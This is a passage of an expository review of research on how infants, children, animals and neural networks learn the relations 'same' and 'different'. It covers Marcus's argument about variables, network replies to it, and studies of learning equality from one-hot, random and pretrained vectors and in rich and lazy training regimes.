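In the most recent study, four-year-olds succeeded without such help. Shivaram and colleagues tested 79 children with vertical pairs of simple, familiar shapes. The children scored 67% with "same" samples, 66% with "different" samples and 68% with a mixture, all above chance. The similar scores indicate that four-year-olds do not pass only by always choosing the "same" pair. Another 31 children, who saw horizontal pairs over 16 trials, scored 72%. The researchers suggest that the unusual shapes in the earlier studies drew attention to the objects. The selection of children may also matter, because Shivaram and colleagues excluded 20 who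 failed at least one of three easy matching trials, while Kroupin and Carey did not use this filter.

Shivaram and colleagues think children need the concepts to succeed, and treat the use of relational words as a sign of having them. In the second experiment, children who used such words in both explanations averaged 98%, against 58% for those who never did. In the first, the corresponding scores were 79% and 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .079). Some children in each experiment passed without using the words at all. As in Hochmann's study, the children gave their explanations after making their choices, so we can't tell whether the words led to success or success led to the words.

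Three-year-olds could help settle the matter, since only about half of them understand "same" and "different". Kroupin and Carey propose giving them the number and size games and checking which children know the words. If the games help only the children who know them, then children probably need something that comes with the words before attention can make a difference. If the games also help the other children, then a usable idea of sameness must come before the words.

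## Marcus's argument that networks need symbols for identity

Infants can recognize a pattern of sameness before they know any words for it, and one experiment showing this started a long dispute about neural networks. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues played two minutes of synthetic speech to seven-month-olds. Some infants heard sentences of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti". Each infant heard 16 different sentences three times.

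The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed next to the loudspeaker, and the experimenters measured how long each infant looked towards it while a sentence repeated. As in the habituation studies, infants who had learned ABA should look longer during "wo fe fe".

| Patterns | Infants who looked longer during the unfamiliar pattern | Mean time, familiar pattern | Mean time, unfamiliar pattern |
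|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 6.3 s | 9.0 s |
| ABA and ABB, speech sounds controlled | 15 of 16 | 5.6 s | 7.35 s |
| AAB and ABB | 16 of 16 | 6.4 s | 8.5 s |

The controlled version was needed because some of the original training sentences alternated voiced and unvoiced consonants in the same order as the test sentences. An infant could have learned that order and ignored the repetition. In the controlled version every training consonant was voiced, so infants could not learn an order of voiced and unvoiced sounds from the training sentences. Comparing AAB with ABB also rules out the possibility that infants listened only for a doubled syllable, since both patterns contain one.

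Marcus and colleagues also trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and uses a copy of its previous hidden layer as memory. The network learned to predict the next syllable in the training sentences, but it could not distinguish the two patterns when the syllables were new. A learner that only counts which syllable follows which would also fail, because it has no counts for new syllables. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

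In *Does generalization in infant learning implicate abstract algebra-like rules?*, McClelland and Plaut (1999) replied that the infants could have extracted statistical information instead, and that the findings therefore had no bearing on whether infants learn abstract rules. The looking times show that infants noticed a difference between the patterns, but not that an infant who heard "wo fe" would expect "wo" next.

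### Operations over variables

Marcus published a more general argument in 1998, and developed it in a 2001 book, that does not depend on the evidence from infants. It concerns rules that apply to every item of some kind and give each item its own output. The simplest is identity, f(x) = x. Someone who has read "a rose is a rose" and "a frog is a frog" can complete "a blicket is a ..." without having seen the word "blicket" before. Similarly, most people who see 1010 paired with 1010 and 0100 paired with 0100 will pair 1111 with 1111, even though both examples end in 0 and a rule whose output always ends in 0 would fit them equally well.

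Networks of the usual kind have trouble with such cases because they learn about each output separately. The weights leading to the unit for the fourth digit train independently of those leading to the other units, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't teach the network to copy the fourth. Vilcu and Hadley (2001) write in *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks* that many regard this independence as the major weakness of networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradients. A symbolic system instead applies a single copying operation to any value of x.

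Marcus accepted that some neural networks with explicit machinery for variables could account for the infants' behaviour. But he regarded these networks as implementations of symbol manipulation, so their success would not show that symbols were unnecessary. He argued that a network can extend identity to items outside its training only if it has operations over variables. A counterexample would need to be a network that extends identity in this way although its designer gave it no variables.

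### Weights that never train

The core of the argument is a fact about gradient descent. Take a feed-forward network that is learning basic equality. Each hidden unit j starts by computing a weighted sum of the inputs,

zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢWᵢⱼ.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the error L for the weight Wᵢⱼ is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zⱼ) · xᵢ.

If the input xᵢ is zero in every training example, this product is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. Some training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but for this weight the shrinkage doesn't depend on the task.

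Suppose there are four objects with one-hot codes: apple (1000), hammer (0100), shoe (0010) and kumquat (0001). A pair is represented by joining two codes, so apple–hammer is 1000 0100. The network trains on the nine ordered pairs that apples, hammers and shoes can form. The fourth and eighth inputs, which represent a kumquat in first and second place, are zero throughout training.

Suppose also that training finds a perfect solution for the nine pairs, with two hidden units for each trained object. One apple unit has a weight of +1 from "apple first" and −1 from "apple second", and the other has the opposite signs. The hammer and shoe units are wired the same way. After ReLU, all six units output 0 for apple–apple, while one apple unit and one hammer unit output 1 for apple–hammer. The six outputs add up to 0 for every "same" pair and 2 for every "different" pair, and the network answers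 "different" if the total is above 1.

For kumquat–kumquat, each hidden unit receives the sum of two weights that never changed. If the six sums are 0.9, −0.4, 0.7, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.8, the positive ones add up to 1.9 and the network wrongly answers "different". With other starting values the total might be 0.6, and the network would answer "same", but only by luck.

If a teapot is also left out of training, the pairs kumquat–kumquat and kumquat–teapot differ only in whether the network uses its starting weights for "kumquat second" or for "teapot second". Both sets of weights come from the same random distribution, so over many random starts the network labels the two pairs "same" equally often. Its expected score on a balanced test of such pairs is therefore exactly 50%, however long it trains.

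A network that has to predict the next syllable has a further problem in its output weights. If pₖ is the probability it gives to syllable k, and tₖ is 1 when k is correct and 0 otherwise, the gradient for the weight from hidden unit j to output k is hⱼ(pₖ − tₖ). For a syllable that never occurs in training, tₖ is always 0 and the gradient is never negative. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of every new syllable, including the one that is correct at test.

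The argument applies to any input that stays constant during training, whether or not its value is zero. Vilcu and Hadley's codes used −1 for an absent feature, so every weight had a gradient. But an input that is −1 in every example acts like part of the constant bⱼ, and the network still cannot learn what should happen when that input changes to 1.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

Geiger and colleagues accept this derivation but argue that it applies only to some ways of coding objects as numbers. Four coloured shapes illustrate this, with made-up values for the last two codes. A network trains on the first three shapes and then receives the blue triangle as input.

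| Object | One-hot | Properties (red, blue, sides) | Random | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 3 | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9, −0.3 |
| Red square | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 4 | −0.6, −0.5 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Blue square | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 4 | 0.5, −0.6 | −0.7, 0.1 |
| Blue triangle (new) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 3 | −0.7, 0.4 | 0.1, −0.8 |
| Untrained dimension? | yes, the fourth | no | no | no |

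The one-hot code fails because the blue triangle has its own dimension, whose weights were never trained. With the property code, training has already included something blue and something with three sides, so all the relevant weights are trained. Binary property codes cause problems only when a property is new. If the blue square had been missing from training, "blue" would always have been zero and its weights would be untrained. The number of sides avoids this problem because one dimension covers all values and is never zero. A pentagon would use trained weights, although the network could still make errors on a value missing from training.

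Random vectors do not reserve any dimension for an object or property. Like one-hot codes, they only identify the object. In the random column, no straight line separates the red shapes from the blue ones. Representation pretraining makes the vectors reflect the objects' properties. It trains a classifier to predict each object's colour and number of sides, adjusting both the classifier's weights and the input vectors to reduce its errors. In the pretrained column, the two numbers in each vector have a positive sum for red shapes and a negative sum for blue ones. The first number minus the second is positive for triangles and negative for squares.

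Featural codes, which include the one-hot and property codes, are easy for a researcher to read because each dimension has a meaning. For the same reason, a dimension can go unused in training. With non-featural codes, every object in training affects every weight. This removes the obstacle in the derivation but does not guarantee that a network will learn equality. The experiments on a = b in the next section test whether it does.

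The distinction also affects how to read the infant study. In the version with controlled speech sounds, voicing did not vary during training, so a network with a single voicing input that learned only from those sentences would have no experience of voicing changes before the test. The infants had heard speech with both voiced and unvoiced consonants for seven months. This raises the question of how much earlier experience a network should have before it is compared with them.

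### The replies of 1999

Elman and Seidenberg tried to supply that experience. Elman, who invented the simple recurrent network, had already argued in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that neither lists of cases nor fully abstract rules capture most human behaviour. In the new simulation, they first trained a network on 50,000 syllables, drawn from 120 types, to indicate whether each syllable was the same as the one before. They then trained it to output 0 for 16 ABA sentences and 1 for 16 ABB sentences. Finally, they tested it on four sentences made of syllables that had occurred in the first stage but not the second. Its outputs were 0.004 and 0.008 for the ABA sentences and 0.853 and 0.622 for the ABB sentences.

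Marcus objected that this network had learned from explicit feedback, which the infants never received. He also argued that the rule was hidden in the external teacher that supplied the labels, since the teacher had to output 1 whenever x = y. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, answered that training a network to sort stimuli into two groups does not turn it into a rule. Marcus agreed that the network itself did not implement a rule, but maintained that the whole system did, because it included the teacher. This reply seems weak, since the teacher is absent during the test and so cannot be what handles the new sentences. His objection about feedback is stronger, because without feedback it is unclear how an infant would learn to compare syllables.

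The result also depended heavily on the network's starting weights and on how the syllables' codes overlapped. Vilcu and Hadley repeated the simulation with 64 networks, each with different starting weights, and counted a success when all four outputs were within 0.3 of their targets. Only 15 networks succeeded. Elman's network would have failed, because its output of 0.622 was too far from the target of 1. Under a looser criterion that Elman's result did meet, 23 succeeded. When Vilcu and Hadley made the codes for the training and test syllables more alike, 40 of the 64 met the strict criterion. The networks did far better than chance, which Vilcu and Hadley put at about 1%.

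Altmann and Dienes (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, used a simple recurrent network with an extra layer between the input and hidden layers, a model they had developed earlier with Gao. After training, they froze the weights leading into the hidden layer and let the rest keep adjusting during the test. They presented the new test syllables through input units that had not been used in training. With ten repetitions of each test sentence, the network's predictions were significantly closer to the actual syllables when the sentence followed the familiar pattern.

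The model avoids the problem of untrained weights by training them during the test. Marcus's original paper had wrongly stated that an earlier form of the model needed examples of acceptable test sentences. He conceded the error but suspected that the network was translating new syllables into old ones instead of learning a rule. He trained it on ABA sentences and then gave it "wo fe wo" repeatedly, so that it could learn to treat "wo" like "ga" and "fe" like "ti". Next he compared "fe wo fe" with "fe wo wo". A learner of ABA should predict "fe wo fe" better, but the model predicted "fe wo wo" better, presumably because it had learned to predict "wo" at the end. Marcus noted that nobody knew what infants would do in the same test. He also pointed out that the network appeared to switch back and forth between the two patterns if one looked only at its most active output, as was common.

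Negishi changed the input code to represent each syllable by real numbers for vowel height and where in the mouth the speaker forms the sound. The network then made larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus replied that such an input acts as a register, a storage slot that can hold any value. A single connection with a weight of 1 can copy any value to the output, so in his view Negishi had given the network a variable. If that is right, the dispute is partly about what counts as a variable, and the same objection could apply to any network whose inputs are real numbers.

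Christiansen and Curtin also replied, using an existing model of how infants divide speech into words. They showed that the model's internal states for the two patterns could be told apart. Marcus answered that this was almost bound to happen, since they were separating only four distinct sentences in a space of 80 dimensions, one for each hidden unit. He added that internal states matter only if they have a causal effect on behaviour. Later experiments use interchange interventions to test for such an effect.

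These exchanges did not settle the matter, partly because the modellers measured success in different ways. Some compared prediction errors, others looked at the activity of one output, and Christiansen and Curtin analysed hidden units. A small but reliable difference could count as a success even if the network often gave the wrong answer. The infant data could not be used to choose between these standards because they too showed only a difference between two averages. Most of the models were also hard to accept as ordinary networks because they had special features, such as frozen weights or labels that infants do not get.

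### Building equality in

Nearly twenty years later, Weyde and Kopparti (2018) argued for a stricter standard in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*. They held that a learner that has acquired an identity rule should always apply it correctly, at least to artificial data without noise. They used 12 letters with one-hot codes, six for training and six for validation and testing. They trained a feed-forward network and three kinds of recurrent network to sort three-letter sequences by pattern, for example into ABA and ABB. All reached 100% on the training sequences but only 50% to 55% on new letters, where chance was 50%. When the recurrent networks had to predict the third letter, they scored 0%, below the 8.3% expected from guessing among 12 letters, because they had learned to predict only letters from the training set, as the gradient on the output side implies.

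Untrained weights do not explain all of this. In a further experiment, training and testing used the same 12 letters but different sequences. If "ded" was in the test set, for instance, "ede" was in another set. Accuracy was still 50%. Weyde and Kopparti attribute this to the lack of anything in the network that indicates which inputs belong together. The input for "d in first place" is no more closely connected to "d in third place" than to "k in second place", so the network has to learn every correspondence by itself.

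The amount of training may matter too. Twelve letters form only 132 ABA sequences, and about half of them went into the training set. Each network processed the whole training set as one batch, ten times, so it adjusted its weights only ten times. The experiment shows that making all the inputs active is not enough under these conditions, but it leaves open whether more varied training would succeed.

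Weyde and Kopparti built the comparisons into the network. They added units with fixed weights that compute |x − y| for each pair of corresponding inputs, such as "d in first place" and "d in third place". Further units add up these differences for each pair of positions. With one-hot codes, the total is 0 if the two letters are the same and 2 if they are different, so these units compute basic equality before any learning.

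How well this worked depended on where they attached the units. Supplying only the separate input comparisons raised accuracy on new letters to at most 65%. Supplying the totals as extra inputs raised it to between 55% and 75%, while adding the same totals to the hidden layer raised it to 100% in every network. Weyde and Kopparti could not fully explain why the totals helped more in the hidden layer.

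Even with the totals in the hidden layer, the best network predicted the next letter with only 22% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 100% once Weyde and Kopparti added a component that estimates which earlier letter will repeat and raises that letter's probability directly. The same component slightly improved predictions of characters in English books and notes in folk songs, so it did not interfere with ordinary learning.

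A later proposal, *Relational Weight Priors in Neural Networks for Abstract Pattern Learning and Language Modelling* (2021), builds equality into a prior on the weights (a preference for certain weights before training) and also tests it on separate sets of letters. Both proposals agree with Marcus that a standard network lacks something it needs. Geiger and colleagues think the one-hot code is at fault and that a better code makes the added machinery unnecessary. More recent architectures with separate channels for relations again use a structural solution, but a less specific one.

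### A recurrent network that learns ABA

To test their diagnosis on Marcus's own problem, Geiger and colleagues trained a recurrent network on ABA sequences without counterexamples or labels. They used an LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which learns when to write to its memory, keep the contents or use them. Each item was a vector of two numbers, and the network had 100 hidden dimensions.

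Geiger and colleagues also had to change the network's output. A standard language model gives a probability to each word on a fixed list, so it cannot learn to produce words that never occur in training. Their network produced a vector instead. During training, the error was the squared distance between this vector and the vector of the item that came next. During testing, the network's prediction was the item with the closest vector, chosen from both old and new items.

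The 20 training items form 20 × 19 = 380 ABA sequences in which A and B differ. In the test, the network received a start marker and a new item x. It then had to produce any item other than x, followed by x again and an end marker. The hard part was repeating x, which had never occurred in training.

The best version of the network learned to do this, but slowly. It needed tens of thousands of presentations, dozens for each of the 380 sequences. It was nearly perfect on the training sequences long before it could handle new items. Representation pretraining did not clearly help.

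A set of weights that Geiger and colleagues worked out by hand shows one way in which such a network can solve the problem. When x arrives, the memory stores ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the positive and negative parts of the vector. At the next step the network blocks new input, keeps the memory as it is and outputs

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

This recovers x exactly, whatever its values. The first output is x/2, which is not always closer to x than to every other item, so this solution would not always pass the experiment's test. It proves that an LSTM can copy a new item, but the trained networks may have found another method.

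The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a network needs variables built in by its designer to extend an identity pattern to new items. Nothing in the LSTM specified that the third item should equal the first, and the training set contained only correct sequences. The experiment also answers Marcus's complaint about feedback in his criticism of Seidenberg and Elman.

However, the experiment does not refute the derivation about untrained weights. Marcus's claim was about items outside the training space, which is roughly the region the training vectors cover. As in most such tests, the new vectors came from the same random source as the old ones, so they would mostly have fallen within that region. The result therefore undermines a different step in the argument, the inference that people must have operations over variables because they can handle new objects. That inference requires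 the objects to be new in every relevant dimension, and whether they are depends on how the brain codes them.

Marcus could also repeat his reply to Negishi. The inputs and outputs are real numbers, and the LSTM has a memory that can hold them, so he might count the memory as a register. It does behave like one in the hand-made solution, where it stores x and returns it regardless of what x is. But an LSTM's memory is general-purpose, and training has to determine what it stores and when. If a learned use of memory counts as a variable, then identity may still require variables, but a designer doesn't have to supply them.

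The network's task also differed from the infants'. It had to copy an item, rather than judge whether two items were the same or tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe". It also learned far more slowly, needing hundreds of times as many sentences as the 48 that the infants heard in two minutes. Infants bring months of experience with speech, but Geiger and colleagues gave this network only one kind of earlier experience, learning the properties of individual items, and it did not close the gap.

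## Learning simple equality from arbitrary vectors

Hierarchical equality involves three equality judgements, so a network that cannot learn a = b for new objects is unlikely to learn the larger task. Random vectors avoid the untrained weights that make one-hot codes fail, but this alone does not show that a plain feed-forward network can represent equality, or that gradient descent can find suitable weights from a reasonable number of examples.

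### A solution set by hand

Geiger and colleagues settle the matter of representation by choosing the weights themselves. Their network has two hidden units for each dimension of the object vectors. One computes ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) and the other computes ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ). At most one of the two is above zero, and its value is the gap between aᵢ and bᵢ. Adding up all the units gives the total absolute difference between the objects:

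D(a, b) = Σᵢ [ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) + ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ)] = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Suppose an apple is (0.4, −0.3) and a hammer is (0.1, 0.5). The four hidden units then have these values:

| Hidden unit | apple–apple | apple–hammer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a₁ − b₁) | 0 | 0.3 |
| ReLU(b₁ − a₁) | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(a₂ − b₂) | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(b₂ − a₂) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total, D | 0 | 1.1 |

The output layer uses D as the score for "different" and a constant t as the score for "same", and the network outputs the label with the higher score. If t is 0.2, the network outputs "same" for apple–apple, where D is 0, and "different" for apple–hammer, where D is 1.1.

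These weights work for objects other than apples and hammers, such as a kumquat at (−0.2, 0.6), because all objects share the same dimensions. The one-hot network had the same pattern of +1 and −1 weights, but it failed on kumquats because each of its dimensions represented a single object.

### Why no network is exactly right

The hand-set network wrongly outputs "same" for the apple and a different object at (0.5, −0.3), because the two are only 0.1 apart. A smaller t would fix this case, but the network would still be wrong about any different object close enough to the apple.

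Geiger and colleagues prove that any network of this kind that correctly labels even one identical pair must also label some non-identical pairs "same". Let g(a, b) be the score for "same" minus the score for "different". The network computes g from weighted sums and ReLUs, so g is continuous, which means that it cannot jump when the input changes slightly. If the network correctly labels apple–apple, g is above zero there, and it stays above zero when one of the second apple's numbers changes by a tiny enough amount. The two objects are then no longer identical, but the network still outputs "same". Extra layers would not help, because g would still be continuous.

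The one exception is the hand-set network with t = 0, which classifies every pair correctly if a tie between the two scores counts as "same", since D is zero only when the objects are identical. But gradient descent is unlikely to find this solution, because training pushes the scores apart.

The proof matters little in practice because it relies on pairs that are arbitrarily close together. For a finite set of objects, any positive t below the smallest D between two different objects classifies every pair correctly. Random objects are also rarely close when they have many dimensions. Suppose an experimenter draws each number uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten numbers per object, D between different objects averages about 3.3, and the chance that it falls below 0.5 is less than one in three million. With two numbers per object, D would fall below 0.5 for about a third of different pairs,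 so the network would need a much smaller t.

Some tolerance is even useful outside mathematics, where two views of the same apple never produce exactly the same numbers.

### Training on random vectors

To find out whether training leads to a solution, Geiger and colleagues trained networks on pairs of random vectors, adjusting the weights after every pair. The two vectors were identical in half of the pairs. The test pairs had the same split and used only new vectors. Networks with 100 hidden units rose above chance almost immediately, mostly passed 90% accuracy after 1,000 examples and were nearly perfect by about 1,250. Those with 10-dimensional vectors learned fastest.

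Networks with 10, 25 or 50 hidden units also learned the task but needed more examples. The hand-set solution for 10-dimensional objects uses only 20 hidden units, so a layer of 100 is larger than equality requires. The extra units presumably help because a larger layer has more units whose initial weights are close to useful ones.

The figure of 1,000 examples applies to well-tuned networks. Geiger and colleagues tried several learning rates, layer sizes and penalties on large weights, and their main graphs show the best combination. The change from one-hot to random vectors may not explain all of the improvement over earlier failures, because Weyde and Kopparti updated their networks' weights only ten times, while Geiger and colleagues did so more than a thousand times.

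Still, the result counters the claim that a network needs a built-in comparison to judge whether new objects are equal. The training pairs were labeled as equal or unequal, but the network's design did not match each number in one object with the corresponding number in the other. The network had to learn all ten correspondences from examples.

### Pretraining the vectors

Geiger and colleagues also tried representation pretraining, which adjusts the vectors to reflect the objects' properties. They gave each object a random "yes" or "no" label for each of several properties, then trained a linear classifier (with no hidden layer) on these labels for ten passes through the data.

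The effect on a vector is easy to work out for a single property. Suppose the classifier scores the property as w·x plus a constant and converts the score into a probability p of "yes". If y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and η is the learning rate, each step changes the object's vector x by

η(y − p)w.

Objects with the property move in the direction of w, and objects without it move in the opposite direction, so the two groups separate even though their starting positions were random.

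Pretraining on 3, 5 or 10 properties made the networks learn equality faster, with larger gains from more properties. The labels were random, so they could not have taught the networks anything about equality. Pretraining likely helps by making different objects easier to tell apart. Two objects have a 1 in 8 chance of matching on all properties when there are three binary properties, and a 1 in 1,024 chance when there are ten, so pretraining on ten properties separates almost every pair along at least one direction.

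Geiger and colleagues suggest that evolution and everyday perception might prepare infants and animals much as pretraining prepares the networks. They concede that their sparse, artificial pretraining is far from an accurate model of such experience. Simple equality does not require pretraining, since the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy with purely random vectors.

### Rich and lazy learning

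These experiments show that networks can learn equality, but not what their weights look like afterwards or why some networks need far more data than others. Tong and Pehlevan address both problems using learning richness, the degree to which a network's hidden layer changes during training. Their network has m hidden units and no constants:

f(x) = (1 / (γ√d)) Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x).

Here x is the concatenation of the two objects' vectors, d is the number of dimensions per object, wᵢ contains the weights into hidden unit i, and aᵢ is the unit's output weight. The network classifies a pair as "same" when f is above zero. Every training pair consists of objects from a fixed set of L random objects, or symbols.

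The parameter γ controls richness. At γ = 1, the rich setting, the hidden weights must change substantially to fit the training labels. At γ = 0.00001, the lazy setting, the formula multiplies the output by 100,000, so tiny weight changes are enough and the hidden layer stays close to its random initialisation. Tong and Pehlevan also multiply the learning rate by γ² to keep the steps in proportion.

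Rich networks develop two kinds of hidden unit, parallel and antiparallel. Each unit has one set of weights, v, for the first object, a, and another, v′, for the second, b. In a parallel unit the two sets are equal, so the unit responds to v·(a + b). In an antiparallel unit they are opposite, so it responds to v·(a − b), which is zero whenever the objects are identical. Parallel units get positive output weights, which favour "same", and antiparallel units get negative ones.

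Four such units are enough to build a rough equality detector. Let A be the sum of the first object's numbers and B the sum of the second's. With weights of +1 and −1, the two parallel units add up to |A + B| and the two antiparallel units to |A − B|. If the negative output weights are ρ times as large as the positive ones, then, leaving out the scaling factor,

f = |A + B| − ρ|A − B|.

The apple's numbers add up to 0.1 and the hammer's to 0.6. For apple–apple, f is 0.2, so the network outputs "same". For apple–hammer, f is 0.7 − 0.5ρ. If ρ is 1, f is 0.2 and the network wrongly outputs "same", but if ρ is 3, f is −0.8 and the output is correct. The negative output weights therefore have to be larger in magnitude than the positive ones. For random objects, the network classifies a "different" pair correctly with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% when ρ is 1 and about 94% when ρ is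 10.

The antiparallel units do the same job as the differences in Geiger's hand-set solution, while the parallel units replace the constant t. If all the inputs become 100 times larger, both parts of f grow by the same factor, so the answer stays the same, whereas it could change in a network that relied on a fixed t.

A short calculation suggests why training favours this structure. Suppose each hidden unit squares its weighted sum instead of applying ReLU, and the objects are random vectors whose numbers have variance 1/d. The unit's average output is |v + v′|²/d for "same" pairs and (|v|² + |v′|²)/d for "different" pairs. The gap between the two averages is

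2(v·v′)/d.

If the total size of the weights is fixed, this gap is largest when v′ = v and most negative when v′ = −v. Tong and Pehlevan prove a result of this kind for squaring units with fixed output weights and unlimited training data. For ReLU networks, they give an approximation that treats the weights as random walks, and they report simulations in which the weights became parallel and antiparallel.

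### How many symbols a rich network needs

The approximation also leads to a formula for accuracy on new objects when a rich network trains on at least three symbols:

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first ½ is there because the antiparallel units cancel on every "same" pair, so the network gets all of those right. Φ gives its accuracy on "different" pairs.

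For L = 3, the fraction under the root is 12/14.84, or about 0.81. Its square root is 0.90, and Φ(0.90) is about 0.82, so overall accuracy is about 91%. For L = 5, the fraction is 40/14.84, its square root is 1.64 and Φ(1.64) is about 0.95, so overall accuracy is about 97.5%. Accuracy rises with the number of symbols because f is the difference between two sums, one from each type of unit, and the number of independent terms in each sum grows roughly as L² − L. With more terms, chance variation matters less and the larger negative weights determine the answer more reliably.

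In the special case of two symbols, the positive and negative output weights end up about equally large, as when ρ is 1, so the network gets half of the "different" pairs wrong and scores 75% overall.

The formula agrees closely with the simulations, partly because its value of ρ is based on them. The 13 comes from setting ρ to 1.5, close to the 1.56 that Tong and Pehlevan measured in trained networks. Their rough theoretical argument gave a value of 2, which would change the 13 to 5 and raise the estimate for three symbols from 91% to 96%. They also recorded each network's best test accuracy at any point in training, which somewhat overstates performance.

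The figures of 1,000 and 3 do not conflict, because Geiger and colleagues counted training examples, whereas Tong and Pehlevan counted different objects. Three symbols form nine ordered pairs, and Tong and Pehlevan's network trained on these repeatedly, in batches of 128, until well after it had stopped improving on them, so it saw far more than three examples.

From only three objects, the rich network can learn a comparison that works for typical new objects in hundreds of dimensions, though not for all possible ones. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the hidden weights or subtracts them, so if the starting weights are small, the hidden weights end up as approximate combinations of the three training symbols. The network then compares new objects almost entirely by their overlaps with those symbols. Two random objects almost never have the same three overlaps.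 But someone who knew the training symbols could construct two very different objects with identical overlaps, and the network would tend to classify them as the same. One-hot codes are the extreme case, because every new object has zero overlap with every training symbol.

### The lazy regime

A lazy network cannot form parallel and antiparallel weights because its hidden layer barely changes. It can still learn equality from a statistical difference between "same" and "different" pairs. For instance, the sum of all the numbers in an input has twice the variance for "same" pairs, because identical objects contribute equal amounts that cannot offset each other.

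This signal is weak when the objects have many dimensions. In Tong and Pehlevan's proof, each training example contributes evidence of about 1/d towards recognising a new "same" pair. The total evidence from P independent examples grows as P/d, while random variation grows as √P. The evidence outweighs the variation once P is well above d². Independent examples need different symbols, so L must also grow as d². The proof gives an upper bound on the test error of

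O(exp(−L/d²)).

Doubling the number of dimensions, d, should therefore require at most about four times as many symbols for the same accuracy. The proof covers infinitely wide networks with inputs of fixed length, and because it gives only an upper bound, real networks could need fewer symbols. In the simulations, the number of symbols needed grew roughly with d², and lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands. The accuracy of rich networks did not depend on d.

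Tong and Pehlevan call the rich network's behaviour conceptual and the lazy network's perceptual, but the evidence doesn't support so sharp a division, because networks with intermediate γ fell in between. Lazy networks also do more than memorise. On the noisy version of the task, lazier networks usually levelled off at a lower accuracy than rich ones, but at higher noise levels they still tended to outperform the ideal memoriser that Tong and Pehlevan used as a baseline. With enough symbols, rich networks approached the best accuracy possible for a learner that knew how new objects were generated.

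### Tests with images

Tong and Pehlevan then tested the same kind of network on three image tasks, in which "same" no longer meant that two inputs were identical.

In the first task, each image contained two blocks of random black and white pixels on a blank background, and the network had to decide whether the blocks matched, regardless of their positions. Richer networks needed far fewer training patterns to generalize to new ones. Enlarging the image reduced the accuracy of lazier networks, but the richest network remained perfectly accurate.

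The second task used pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares, and counted two shapes as the same if one was a rotation of the other. There are only 18 pentominoes, and the researchers held some out for testing. Richer networks again needed fewer training shapes. Their accuracy fell somewhat in larger images, but much less than that of lazy networks. In earlier work by Gülçehre and Bengio, a similar network did no better than chance on pentominoes unless it was trained with a special curriculum. Tong and Pehlevan found that a sufficiently rich network did not need one.

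The hardest task used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Two different photographs counted as "same" if they belonged to the same class, and the test used classes absent from training. In the main experiment, the equality network received features from VGG-19, an image-recognition network already trained on a separate collection of photographs, rather than raw pixels.

Moderately rich networks generally did better than lazy ones here, but the richest network, with γ = 1, did worst of all. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it overfitted, learning details of the limited training photographs that did not carry over to new classes. This is plausible, since a hidden layer that can change freely can also change in unhelpful ways, but they did not test it separately. The advantage of richness also depended on which layer of VGG-19 supplied the features, with little difference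 for early and late layers.

The weights support the theory more consistently than the scores do. Rich networks developed recognisable versions of parallel and antiparallel weights on all three tasks, and lazy networks did not. For the photographs, the researchers examined the network with γ = 0.1 because the richest network had performed poorly. The alignment was weaker than with random vectors, but it had the expected sign for both kinds of output weight.

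### Could richness explain differences between species?

Tong and Pehlevan suggest that a pigeon may learn equality somewhat like a lazy network, needing long training and remaining sensitive to irrelevant details. They suggest that humans and language-trained apes may be more like rich networks. "Speculating freely", they add that the human capacity for abstraction may come partly from an unusually plastic brain, whose representations change readily to suit a new task.

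Some animal evidence fits the general idea. According to Wright Lab's *Monkey & Pigeon Same/Different Abstract-Concept Learning*, monkeys and pigeons transfer the relation to new pictures better after training on more pictures, just as networks improve with more symbols. A journal abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club reports that rhesus monkeys reached full transfer with 128 training pictures while pigeons needed 256, as the suggestion would predict.

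But a twofold gap is small next to the difference between a rich network that needs about five symbols and a lazy one that needs hundreds. Wright Lab also describes learning in the two species as qualitatively similar, which would be surprising if they were at opposite ends of the scale. The comparison is rough, because photographs are not random vectors and animals do not start from random weights. It is also uncertain where pigeons belong on the scale. *Equality reasoning in neural networks is modulated by learning richness* (Tong, 2025), a conference abstract on the same work, lists pigeons and bees among the animals that learn "same" and "different" easily from few examples.

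A bigger difficulty is that slow learning has several possible causes. In the experiments by Geiger and colleagues, networks with fewer hidden units or without pretrained input vectors learned more slowly, and this did not require a difference in richness. A pigeon might therefore need more training than a chimpanzee because its perception separates the pictures less well, even if its brain changes just as readily during learning.

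Richness may also be too simple a measure. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing learning into rich and lazy overlooks the many ways networks learn features, which depend on the learning algorithm, the architecture and the data. Two species could change their representations by the same amount but in different ways, and one might learn equality much faster.

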